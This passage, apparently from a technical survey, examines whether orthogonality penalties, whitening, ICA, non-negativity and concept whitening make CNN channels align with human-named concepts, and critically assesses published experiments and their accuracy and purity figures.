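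Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021) showed in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* that nearly all common convolutional layers can be made exactly orthogonal if the image wraps around at its borders. Networks usually pad the borders with zeros instead, to keep the map the same size. With this padding, every exactly orthogonal layer is trivial because each filter uses only the central pixel of its patch. A soft penalty avoids this restriction because it requires only approximate orthogonality. Achour and colleagues also proved that, with wrap-around borders, a small penalty implies a nearly orthogonal layer for images of any size. In one example with 128 channels, a penalty of one millionth guarantees that the relevant lengths change by less than 2 percent.

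Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on image classification. The figures are percentages of correct first guesses.

| Network and data | No penalty | Kernel orthogonality | Convolutional orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.30 | 73.32 | 74.13 |

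The convolutional penalty performed best every time, though its advantage over no penalty was smaller in deeper networks and on the larger data set. It lengthened training on ImageNet by 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for the kernel penalty.

Wang and colleagues measured filter similarity by comparing what each channel responds to, rather than its weights. They used guided back-propagation to map how the input pixels influence each channel, then correlated the maps of different channels over the ImageNet validation images. In layer 27 of ResNet-34, the correlations were lower with the convolutional penalty than with the kernel penalty or no penalty. The paper gives histograms but no average, so the size of the reduction is hard to state. The result shows that the channels came to depend on less similar patterns of pixels. This is closer to what someone interpreting channels wants to know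 than a small inner product between filters, but it differs from the correlation of the channels' outputs.

### What orthogonal convolutions are for now

Recent work on orthogonal convolutions mostly concerns their effect on vector lengths. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) build exactly orthogonal layers by composing small orthogonal kernels. Their proofs assume wrap-around borders. They list generative models and stabilising the training of deep networks as uses, but they test the layers mainly on certified robustness, a guarantee that no change to an image smaller than a given size can alter the predicted class.

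An orthogonal layer never increases the distance between two inputs. If the rest of the network does not increase it either, a change to the input can alter the prediction only if its size is at least the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2.

On CIFAR-10, a network tuned for robustness classified 74.0 percent of images correctly. For 64.3 percent of images, the guarantee covered every change up to a length of 36/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A similar network tuned for accuracy classified 91.5 percent correctly but had no guarantees for changes of that size. The method made training a ResNet-34 on full-sized images 13 percent slower with batches of 512 images and 75 percent slower with batches of 128. None of these uses requires a channel to represent anything a person could name.

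### From weights to outputs

Let x now be a flattened input patch and Σ the covariance matrix of its entries. The outputs of the filters at that patch are Kx, and their covariance is

Cov(Kx) = KΣKᵀ.

If the input is already white, its covariance Σ is the identity, and the output covariance KΣKᵀ reduces to KKᵀ, where the rows of K are the filters. Orthonormal filters then have uncorrelated outputs. Huang and colleagues prove this result under the same condition in their paper on weight normalisation.

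Suppose instead that two inputs have variance one and correlation 0.8, so that Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthonormal, with K = I. They pass the inputs on unchanged, so their outputs also have a correlation of 0.8. Turning both filters by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are also orthonormal, but their outputs are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. At 22.5 degrees the correlation is 0.69. L is zero at every angle, so minimizing it does not favor the uncorrelated pair. Orthonormal filters are guaranteed to have uncorrelated outputs only when Σ is a multiple of the identity.

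Real inputs are rarely white in this sense, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and a 3 × 3 patch contains nine neighbouring locations of every input channel. Whitening the layer below would be enough for 1 × 1 filters if no ReLU came in between, but not for 3 × 3 filters, because it leaves correlation between locations.

Convolutional orthogonality has the same limitation, with T in place of K and the covariance of whole images in place of Σ. Achour and colleagues nevertheless write that the features of a nearly orthogonal layer are "mostly uncorrelated", and Wang and colleagues expect small correlations between channels for the same reason. Both inferences are valid only if the inputs are white. Checking whether an orthogonality penalty has decorrelated a layer therefore requires running images through it and measuring the correlations in its outputs.

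### Tests against named concepts

Wang and colleagues wrote that their networks learn "more diverse and expressive features", and in a supplement they checked the features against concepts that people had labelled. They used a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*, similar to Fong and Vedaldi's location test on BRODEN. A channel's score for a concept is the overlap between the channel's active area and the concept's labelled area, divided by the total area the two cover. In two ResNet-34 networks trained on ImageNet, they counted the channels that scored at least 0.04 for some concept, which they called "unique detectors".

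| Block of layers | Channels per layer | Detectors, no penalty | Detectors, convolutional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 64 | 6 | 6 |
| conv3 | 128 | 13 | 14 |
| conv4 | 256 | 47 | 57 |
| conv5 | 512 | 346 | 365 |

The total number of detectors rises from 412 to 442, or 7 percent, and they are spread more evenly over the six kinds of concept in BRODEN. This is evidence in favour of the penalty, based on named concepts instead of accuracy, but it is weak. Each column gives a single count with no spread over repeated training runs, and there is no column for kernel orthogonality. The penalised network was also more accurate, so the extra detectors could have come from better training in general.

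The count also doesn't measure how well concepts are separated, because a channel that passes the test for "dog" is counted even if it responds just as strongly to cauliflowers. Ten channels that all detect dogs count as ten, despite the word "unique". The test therefore shows that slightly more channels matched some concept, but not whether fewer channels were polysemantic or whether each concept occupied fewer channels.

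A constraint with nearly the opposite aim has produced a similar result. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021) describes a training procedure that sorts filters into groups and pushes the filters in each group to respond to similar areas of an image. The paper reports that this also makes networks more interpretable, as measured by the ratio of unique detectors to filters in the last two convolutional layers. If making filters act alike within groups can raise such a score, a higher score is weak evidence that keeping filters apart makes channels readable.

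*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (2024) applies orthogonality more directly to concepts. A final layer of 1 × 1 filters outputs one map per learned concept, and a penalty pushes the weights for different concepts towards orthogonality so that they draw on different feature maps. The measured benefit was a slight gain in perceptual similarity, a score for how alike two images look. The penalty was also used because, on visual inspection, several concepts that mattered for the same class often captured the same thing about it. Since the network finds these concepts without labels, the experiment is evidence about duplication among them, not about whether each matches a concept named in advance.

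## The choice of axes that both constraints leave open

Suppose that a layer meets both constraints exactly, so that its filters are orthonormal and its outputs are white. Its axes still need not match any concept, because rotating them breaks neither constraint. A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, one with QQᵀ = I. It replaces each channel with a weighted sum of the channels but keeps lengths and angles. For white outputs ẑ and orthonormal filters K,

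Cov(Qẑ) = Q Cov(ẑ) Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I,

(QK)(QK)ᵀ = Q(KKᵀ)Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I.

The rotated layer satisfies both constraints as well as the original did, so neither constraint can determine which axes are meaningful. This holds even when the filters are only roughly orthonormal, because the soft penalty L is the same for K and QK. Convolutional orthogonality leaves the same freedom. In a layer with 512 channels, choosing Q means setting 130,816 angles, one for each pair of channels. Concept whitening uses labelled images to choose Q.

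Removing correlation without equalising the variances would leave less freedom to choose axes, because rotating two uncorrelated channels with different variances generally makes them correlated again. Whitening gives every direction a variance of one, so the channels stay uncorrelated under any rotation. This means variance no longer singles out particular axes, but little is lost, since there is no particular reason to expect the directions of greatest and least variance to match concepts.

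### Two concepts in two mixed channels

Take two concepts, "striped" and "red", that occur independently, each in half of all images. Let c₁ be 1 for striped images and −1 for all others, and let c₂ do the same for red. Two channels that output c₁ and c₂ are white, and each carries one concept. But so are the channels

u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and v = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

Both have mean zero and variance one, and their covariance is half the difference between the variances of c₁ and c₂, which is zero.

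| Image | c₁ | c₂ | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and red | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Striped, not red | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Red, not striped | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The images that score highest on channel u are all striped and red, like a barber's pole, and those that score highest on v are striped but not red, like a zebra. Someone who saw only these images would find both channels coherent and might call u a detector of red stripes. But a zebra and a plain red car both score 0 on u, so the score doesn't show which of the two is striped.

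Most concepts are much rarer than this. If each occurs in 1 percent of images, a set of 50,000 contains about 5 images with both and 990 with exactly one. The top ten for u would be five red striped objects followed by a mix of objects that are only striped or only red, so the channel would look polysemantic. About 495 images, all striped, would tie for first place on v, so that channel would look pure. The images that are only red would be at the bottom of its ranking, where people seldom look.

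### Rotating a trained network

The proof allows a trained network's axes to point in any direction, but training might still favour some. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene.

They matched channels with concepts by the overlap between active and labelled areas, as in the ResNet-34 test above, and gave each channel only its highest-scoring concept. Then they counted each matched concept once, even if several channels shared it. As a check, people judged the labels of the 194 channels that human raters had been able to interpret, and accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people.

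Bau and colleagues then drew a rotation Q uniformly at random and applied it to the layer's outputs. The number of matched concepts fell by 80 percent. Partial rotations towards Q left fewer matches the further they turned the axes. The rotations did not affect what the network could classify, because multiplying by Qᵀ before the next layer restores the original outputs exactly.

In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether layers trained on the rotated outputs would lose accuracy. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with rotation and 51.9 percent without. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of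 matched concepts dropped in both.

These experiments show that some directions in the latent space are easier to interpret than others. But they compare the learned axes only with random ones, each of which blends all 256 channels, so some other rotation might match more concepts. Even a channel that matches a concept can be polysemantic.

Bau and colleagues also report a result that seems to count against whitening. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet barely changed its accuracy (50.5 percent, compared with 50.0 without it) but considerably reduced the number of matched concepts. They conjecture that batch normalisation "whitens" the outputs and so makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training, but batch normalisation doesn't remove correlations. It also cannot be harmful in every network, since ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use it and had more matched concepts than any other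 architecture in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

### What a ReLU does to the axes

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation test on three newer networks trained on ImageNet. In a standard ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of concept-matching channels. Rotation made no difference in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU that normally ends each residual block (a group of layers whose input is added back to its output). In ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network that also has no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased the number of matches.

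The results suggest that the nonlinearity ties concepts to axes. The two networks without the ReLU started with far fewer matching channels, which left less room for a drop. But that does not easily explain the increase in ConvNeXt, and the two versions of ResNet-50 differ in little besides the ReLU.

A ReLU can do this because it treats each axis separately. It maps the outputs (1, −1) and (1, −2) to the same result, (1, 0), which removes the difference between them. Converting the outputs to the mixed channels u and v first gives (0, 1.41) and (−0.71, 2.12), which the ReLU maps to (0, 1.41) and (0, 2.12), so they still differ. The choice of axes therefore determines which differences between images reach the next layer.

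Godfrey and colleagues show that later weights can compensate for only two kinds of linear change made before a ReLU: reordering the channels and multiplying them by positive numbers. When they changed a five-layer network and retrained its later layers, random rotations before the ReLU reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings and rescalings. Zhou and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy because they rotated the outputs after the ReLU, where the next layer could undo the rotation.

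This affects whitened layers too. If training changes the filters from K to QK, the ZCA matrix changes from W to QWQᵀ and the whitened outputs change from ẑ to Qẑ. Training can therefore rotate the whitened axes by adjusting the filters, and when a ReLU follows, the network will classify images better with some orientations than with others. The resulting axes will be readable only if a nonlinearity acts directly on the whitened channels. The orientation that helps classification must also have axes that people can name, which is not guaranteed.

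Other tests for special axes do not depend on concept labels. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single channel harmed particular classes more selectively than removing a randomly rotated direction, though the difference in overall accuracy was small.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that separately trained networks do not arrive at the same axes, which suggests that the ReLU and the training images do not fix the axes completely. Except in the narrowest networks, the channels of two trained networks matched each other less well than those of two untrained networks.

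More recent work finds some similarity between the axes of different trained networks. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit of one language model with the most similar unit of another. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs of models. However, the best rotation the researchers could find matched better than the original axes. De Varda and colleagues also report that Khosla and colleagues found better-than-random agreement between the axes of vision networks in 2026. Training seems to favour certain axes, but only weakly, and matching axes do not necessarily represent concepts that people can name.

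### Statistics beyond correlation

Correlation cannot distinguish the pure channels c₁ and c₂ from the mixed channels u and v, but other statistics can. The pure channels are independent, while u and v share one bit of information. For example, v is 0 whenever u is 1.41 or −1.41. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to search for independent axes.

ICA assumes that the observed values are x = As, where s contains independent sources and A is an unknown invertible mixing matrix. As *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) explains, ICA can recover A, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the initial whitening of x as solving half of the problem, since it leaves only n(n − 1)/2 of the n² unknowns. The remaining unknown is a rotation, and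 ICA methods differ mainly in how they find it.

One way is to look at fourth powers. Let a channel point at an angle θ between the two concepts, with output y = c₁ cos θ + c₂ sin θ. Its variance is one at every angle, but the average of its fourth power is

E[y⁴] = 1 + sin²(2θ).

The fourth moment of a standardised channel is 1 when the channel carries a single concept and rises to 2 when it is halfway between two, as in u and v. Minimising it recovers c₁ and c₂, although the calculation doesn't show which one is "striped". For rare concepts, mixing lowers the value instead. A concept in 1 percent of images gives 98 when standardised, and an equal mixture of two such concepts gives 50.5. A Gaussian channel gives 3, so in both cases the single-concept channels are furthest from the Gaussian value.

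The method fails for Gaussian sources because rotating independent Gaussian channels with equal variance produces another set of independent Gaussian channels. If the variance is 1, the fourth power averages 3 at every angle. *Independent vector analysis* (2025), an introduction for statisticians, uses this case to show why ICA has to exclude Gaussian sources.

Concepts coded as present or absent are far from Gaussian, so they easily meet that condition. Independence is harder to meet. "Beard" and "necktie" occur together in portraits, so the most independent axes for those portraits cannot be one for "beard" and one for "necktie". The model also assumes that the channels are linear mixtures of the sources and, in this basic form, that there are as many sources as channels.

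### Non-negative outputs

A third way to fix the axes is to forbid negative outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, tried this in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network receives two altered copies of one image, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar outputs while giving different images dissimilar ones. Because the training objective measures similarity by the inner product, it has the same value for every rotation of the outputs:

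(Qf(x))ᵀ(Qf(x′)) = f(x)ᵀf(x′).

Ordinary contrastive learning therefore leaves the axes as undetermined as whitening does. Wang and colleagues changed this by applying a ReLU to the final outputs before computing the inner product. Training pushes the inner product of two unrelated images towards zero. If no output is negative, the products of matching channels cannot cancel, so their sum is zero only if every product is zero. Two unrelated images then cannot activate the same channel. The ReLU also limits how the axes can be rotated. If the outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two channels can swap places, but any other rotation would make some output negative.

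Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the channels, under these assumptions:

- every image belongs to one or more hidden classes, and the two copies in a pair behave like independent draws from the same class;
- each hidden class has at least one image that belongs to it alone;
- there are as many channels as hidden classes.

The proof starts from the fact that any two perfect solutions differ by an orthogonal matrix. An image that belongs to only one class activates only one channel, so multiplying its output by the matrix gives a multiple of one row. That row must be non-negative, and the same argument applies to every class. Two non-negative rows are orthogonal only if no position is non-zero in both, so the matrix can only reorder the channels.

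In the ideal solution, each channel's output is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to its class. These classes come from the pairs used in training and could be as specific as one type of car, so they may not match the concepts people care about. The solution also conflicts with whitening. With ten equally common classes and one class per image, a channel is active only when the others are not, so every pair of channels has a correlation of −0.11. Forcing them to be uncorrelated would mix the classes again.

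In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, about 90 percent of the non-negative outputs were zero for any given image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. The images that most activated a channel also came from the same class more often. When Wang and colleagues used the ten labelled classes to form the pairs, most of the activity was in ten channels, as the theory predicts. Without labels, the assumptions held only approximately, and every image activated at least two channels.

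To measure separation on 100 ImageNet classes, they estimated how much information about the image each channel carries that the other channels lack. The average score rose from 0.69 to 3.87 for the best 100 channels but barely changed over all 2,048, from 0.47 to 0.48, so the improvement was confined to a small part of the layer. The constraint applied to the outputs of a small extra network placed after the convolutional layers, so the experiments do not show that channels inside those layers became easier to interpret.

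Non-negativity seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. After further training with labels, the ImageNet network classified 79.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 77.3 percent for ordinary contrastive learning. In *Beyond Interpretability*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained only a linear classifier on the finished outputs. With correct labels, accuracy was 0.1 points lower than with ordinary contrastive learning on the ImageNet classes and 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-100. With 90 percent label noise, it was 13.7 points higher on the ImageNet classes.

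Wang and colleagues also tested separation on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes whose true factors, such as size and position, are known. For each factor, the score compares the most informative channel with the second most informative, and a score of 1 would mean that a single channel carries all the information. Non-negativity raised the score from 0.037 to 0.065, so nearly all of the mixing remained. They note that their ways of altering images, which were designed for photographs, may not have suited the shapes.

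## Concept whitening: aligning channels with labelled concepts

Rotating white channels leaves them white, so the rotation can serve another purpose. Chen and colleagues, who published concept whitening in December 2020, use the rotation to match axes with concepts. They collect example images of each concept, whiten the outputs of one layer, and rotate them until images of "airplane" score high on one axis, images of "bed" on another, and so on.

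### Concept directions in an ordinary network

Other methods search for concepts in a network after training. One is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017). The user supplies images of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to use a layer's outputs to distinguish the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

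To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", Kim and colleagues measure the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along the vector raises the network's zebra score. Even a meaningless set of images yields some vector, so they typically repeat the training 500 times with different random images and discard concepts whose shares do not differ significantly from 0.5.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, trained a similar classifier for each of 660 objects and parts in BRODEN. Their method, IBD, then rewrites the last layer's weights for a class as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. In one picture of a topiary garden, "hedge" accounted for 21 percent of the class score, six other concepts accounted for 33 percent, and the remaining 46 percent matched no concept.

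Chen and colleagues object that such methods need a latent space in which different concepts lie in different directions, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. For example, the outputs may all lie far from the origin. Two concepts centred at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, but adding 10 to every coordinate moves the centres to (11, 9) and (9, 11), which point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

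Subtracting the mean solves that problem, but the outputs may still form an elongated cloud. Suppose two channels have variance one and a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, and two concepts are centred at (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). The cosine similarity between the centres is 0.92. ZCA whitening moves them to (1.19, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.19), reducing their cosine similarity to 0.47.

This argument works against methods that represent a concept by the direction from the origin to the mean of its images, but it is weaker against TCAV, which uses a linear classifier. Shifting all the outputs by the same amount moves a classifier's boundary without rotating it, and a classifier can also allow for elongation. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, uses the direction Σ⁻¹(m − μ), where m is the mean of the concept's images and μ is the overall mean. For the two concepts above, these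 directions have a cosine similarity of −0.53, so they are clearly distinct.

Real concept vectors sometimes nearly coincide, as with "beard" and "necktie". But *ICON decomposition* (2026) attributes that similarity to the concepts occurring together, which is a different problem from an off-centre or elongated latent space. Similar directions are not necessarily a fault. Kim and colleagues call it natural that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors far from orthogonal.

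### Choosing the rotation

Let ẑ be the whitened outputs for an image, and let column qⱼ of the orthogonal matrix Q be the new axis j. The image's coordinate on that axis is qⱼᵀẑ, and the rotated outputs together are Qᵀẑ. (The transpose is only a convention, since Qᵀ is a rotation too.) If there are k concepts and mⱼ is the average of ẑ over the example images of concept j, the aim is to maximise

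q₁ᵀm₁ + q₂ᵀm₂ + … + qₖᵀmₖ, subject to QᵀQ = I.

Each term is the average score of one concept's images on that concept's axis.

For example, on the mixed channels u and v from the previous section, red images have average outputs of (0.71, −0.71) and striped images (0.71, 0.71). If the first axis is assigned to "red" and the second to "striped", the average outputs of the two concepts on their assigned axes add up to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 before rotation. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees raises this total to its maximum of 2, and the rotated channels are exactly c₂ and c₁, one for each concept.

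The objective does not penalise images without a concept for scoring high on that concept's axis. The main training images average zero on every axis, so a high average for the concept's examples places them above the typical image. But individual images without the concept can still score as high as those examples.

Chen and colleagues describe problems of this kind as NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and therefore improve Q in small steps. As written, however, the objective has an exact solution, because it is an instance of the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If the averages m₁ to mₖ are the columns of M and none is a weighted sum of the others, the best axes are the columns of

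M(MᵀM)^(−1/2).

Huang and colleagues used this same formula to keep filters orthonormal, but here its inputs are concept averages instead of filters. If two averages are less than 90 degrees apart, the formula turns them away from each other, as it does with filters, so neither axis points exactly at its own concept's average.

With a single concept, the best axis points at the concept's average. Its weights on the original channels are proportional to Σ⁻¹(m − μ), the direction that linear discriminant analysis uses. Aligning one axis thus amounts to training a linear classifier to tell the concept's examples from the main images, much as TCAV does. Concept whitening also keeps the axes of different concepts at right angles and gives the later layers the named axes as inputs.

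Small steps still have practical advantages. The filters keep changing during training, so the best Q changes too, and a sudden jump could disrupt the later layers. An ordinary gradient step would leave Q slightly non-orthogonal, so Chen and colleagues use the Cayley transform. Let column j of G be −mⱼ for an axis with a concept and zero for every other axis, and let η be the learning rate. With A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ, the update is

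Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹(I − (η/2)A)Q.

Because Aᵀ = −A, the matrix that multiplies Q is orthogonal, so the new Q is too. For u and v, starting from Q = I with η = 0.1, A has rows (0, −1.41) and (1.41, 0). The first update turns both axes by 8.1 degrees and raises the objective from 1.41 to 1.60.

An axis without a concept moves only to stay at right angles to the others, and rotating all such axes among themselves leaves the objective unchanged. In a layer with 512 channels, seven concepts determine 3,556 of the 130,816 rotation angles, or under 3 percent, and leave 505 axes without a concept. Barton, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* that the network can mix concepts on those axes arbitrarily.

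### Alternating between two tasks

Training switches between classifying the main images and aligning the axes:

1. For each batch of main images, hold Q fixed, adjust the filters and the other weights to improve classification, and update the running averages of μ and W.
2. After every 20 batches, take a batch of example images for each concept and compute G from their whitened outputs.
3. Average G with its earlier values, search for a suitable learning rate and update Q with the Cayley transform. All other weights stay fixed.

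The alignment step therefore changes only Q. The filters never receive a training signal from the concept labels, although they adapt to classification with the current Q in place. Barton and colleagues note this about both the original method and their extension of it, and suggest that future work train the rest of the network on the concepts.

Alignment can therefore turn an axis towards whatever information about airplanes the layer already has, but it does not train the filters to detect airplanes. This is consistent with the result at the second layer, where the "airplane" axis picked out pale objects on blue backgrounds, which is probably the closest that such an early layer could get to "airplane".

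Chen and colleagues start from a trained network and replace one of its batch-normalisation layers with the new module, which whitens the channels with IterNorm's iteration and then rotates them. The network then needs some retraining because rotating channels just before a ReLU changes what the later layers receive, but one more pass through the training images is usually enough. An alignment step usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 matrix inversions, and the team saw no significant slowdown compared with batch normalisation.

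### Reducing each map to a score

In a convolutional network, each axis produces a map, so both alignment and evaluation need to reduce the map to a single activation score. Chen and colleagues compared their four scores in the second and sixteenth layers of a ResNet-18, using AUC to measure how well the assigned axis separated images of its concept from other images.

| Score | Airplane, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 2 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 2 | Person, layer 16 |
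|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.992 | 0.589 | 0.904 | 0.759 | 0.969 |
| Mean of positive values | 0.798 | 0.992 | 0.614 | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
| Mean after max pooling | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.966 |

The mean suits colours and textures that fill an image, while the maximum suits objects that occur in one place. Max pooling followed by averaging behaves more like the mean in early layers, where the maps are large, and more like the maximum in late layers, where only a few values remain to average. This combined method was within 0.02 of the best score in every column.

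Of the four ways to score a channel, only the mean is linear in the outputs. With the others, the score of a rotated channel is not a weighted sum of the original channels' scores, so the exact solution for Q no longer applies.

### Accuracy on scenes

The main experiments used Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The concepts came from MS COCO, whose images have labelled boxes marking 80 kinds of object. Chen and colleagues cropped the images to these boxes and used the crops as concept examples, so they needed no concept labels for the Places365 photographs.

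The accuracy for each of four architectures is an average over five runs, with three randomly chosen concepts each, and over different positions of the module. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, concept whitening | Top-5, original | Top-5, concept whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
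| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 53.6 | 53.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 84.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 |

All the differences are under one percentage point. Raising the number of concepts in ResNet-18 from three to nine lowered performance by less than half a point.

Accuracy varied by layer, however, and was lowest with the module in the late layers, where the axes match their concepts best. In ResNet-18, top-1 accuracy was 53.9 or 54.0 percent with the module in the second to twelfth layers but 53.5 percent with it in the sixteenth. In ResNet-50, it was 55.2 or 55.3 percent up to the fourteenth layer and between 54.6 and 54.8 percent from the seventeenth on.

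The modified networks also had an extra pass through the training images, which might explain why ResNet-50 improved with the module in its early layers. Chen and colleagues give no figures for the original networks after the same additional training, so concept whitening could reduce accuracy slightly more than the table suggests, though probably still not by much.

### Similarity between concepts

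To test whether concepts had moved apart, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with seven COCO concepts assigned to axes of the sixteenth layer. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of concept images in the latent space. Let d_pq be the average over pairs with one image of concept p and one of concept q, and d_pp the average within concept p. Their measure is the ratio

d_pq / √(d_pp d_qq),

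which is low when images of different concepts are much less alike than images of the same concept.

They compared this network with an ordinary one and with one trained with an auxiliary loss, an added objective that made the first few axes classify the concepts directly. The last column below, which is not in their paper, is a rough value for the similarity within concepts, calculated by dividing the average between-concept similarity by the average ratio.

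| Sixteenth layer | Average ratio | Similarity between concepts | Similarity within concepts (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Batch normalisation with auxiliary loss | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Concept whitening | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The drop from 0.94 to 0.35 is large, but it is weak evidence of alignment. Rotation keeps lengths and angles, so it cannot change a cosine similarity. If the vectors are linear in the layer's outputs, as they are when each map is averaged or flattened, replacing the learned Q with a random rotation would not change the ratio. The improvement must then come from whitening and the retraining that went with it, not from matching axes to concepts. Chen and colleagues do not say how they turned the maps into vectors for this test, and with max pooling the ratio would stay only approximately the same. A network with whitening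 but no concept labels might have done equally well, but they did not report one.

The last column also shows that images of the same concept became much less alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.14. Whitening amplifies variation along directions in which the outputs vary little, and two pictures of airplanes can differ in hundreds of such directions. The ratio fell because the similarity between concepts dropped by a larger factor than the similarity within them.

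Chen and colleagues conclude from the auxiliary-loss comparison that classifying concepts well does not guarantee that they are orthogonal, and that whitening is crucial for representing pure concepts. The figures support the first conclusion. But the auxiliary loss acted directly on only a few of the 512 axes, and a cosine similarity computed over all 512 can easily miss effects on those few. The comparison therefore does not show whether those axes were any less pure.

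### How pure the aligned axes are

Rotating by Q can change the AUC of a single channel without changing the cosine similarity between any two images. Channel u ranks striped images above the others with an AUC of 0.875 before the rotation, and the "striped" channel does so with an AUC of 1 afterward. Purity measured by AUC is therefore the right kind of evidence for alignment.

Chen and colleagues chose 14 of the 80 COCO concepts at random and split them into two groups of seven. For each group, they trained eight ResNet-18 networks, each with the module in a different layer, for a total of 16 networks. On held-out crops, they measured how well each axis ranked its own concept above the other 79. They compared the results with concept vectors from TCAV and IBD and with the best single filter for each concept in an ordinary network.

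The aligned axes were generally the purest, though not for every concept in every layer. Purity tended to rise with depth. In the table of activation scores, for example, the AUC for "airplane" rose from 0.818 in the second layer to 0.993 in the sixteenth.

The comparison with the best filter is the most informative about whether a single channel can represent a concept. An ordinary layer has hundreds of filters to choose from, but the assigned axis usually did better than the best of them. Training with labelled examples can therefore concentrate more of the evidence for a concept on one channel than ordinary training does.

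The advantage over TCAV and IBD is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained the TCAV and IBD vectors to separate crops of one object from random Places365 images, most of which show whole scenes, but tested them on separating those crops from crops of other objects. A classifier could do well in training partly by recognising close-up crops, which would not help in the test. Concept whitening was trained on crops of seven different objects, and the orthogonality of Q kept their axes perpendicular. Vectors trained against other COCO crops would have been a fairer comparison.

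Other differences make it hard to say which part of the method raised the purity. TCAV and IBD were applied to networks without whitening or the additional training, and this comparison did not include the network with the auxiliary loss. The error bars come from splitting the test images into five parts, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

Chen and colleagues also followed individual images from layer to layer. A picture of a bed with blue covers ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis in early layers, and the order reversed in later ones. They interpret such paths as the gradual learning of a concept. However, each position of the module required a separate network, so the path joins points from several networks rather than one.

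These results are all from 2020, but the method is still in use. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to crystal structures. Barton and colleagues used it as the baseline in their 2026 experiments, where it had more difficulty with fine-grained concepts such as the colours of different parts of a bird. *DDxBasis* (2026), a study of medical image classification, includes "whitened PCA as in Concept Whitening" among 19 methods for comparison.

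### Measuring what a concept contributes

An axis can rank airplanes perfectly even if the rest of the network ignores it. To measure how much the classification depends on an axis, Chen and colleagues randomly exchange its values among the test images and leave all other axes alone. The concept importance of axis j is

CIⱼ = loss after the exchange / original loss.

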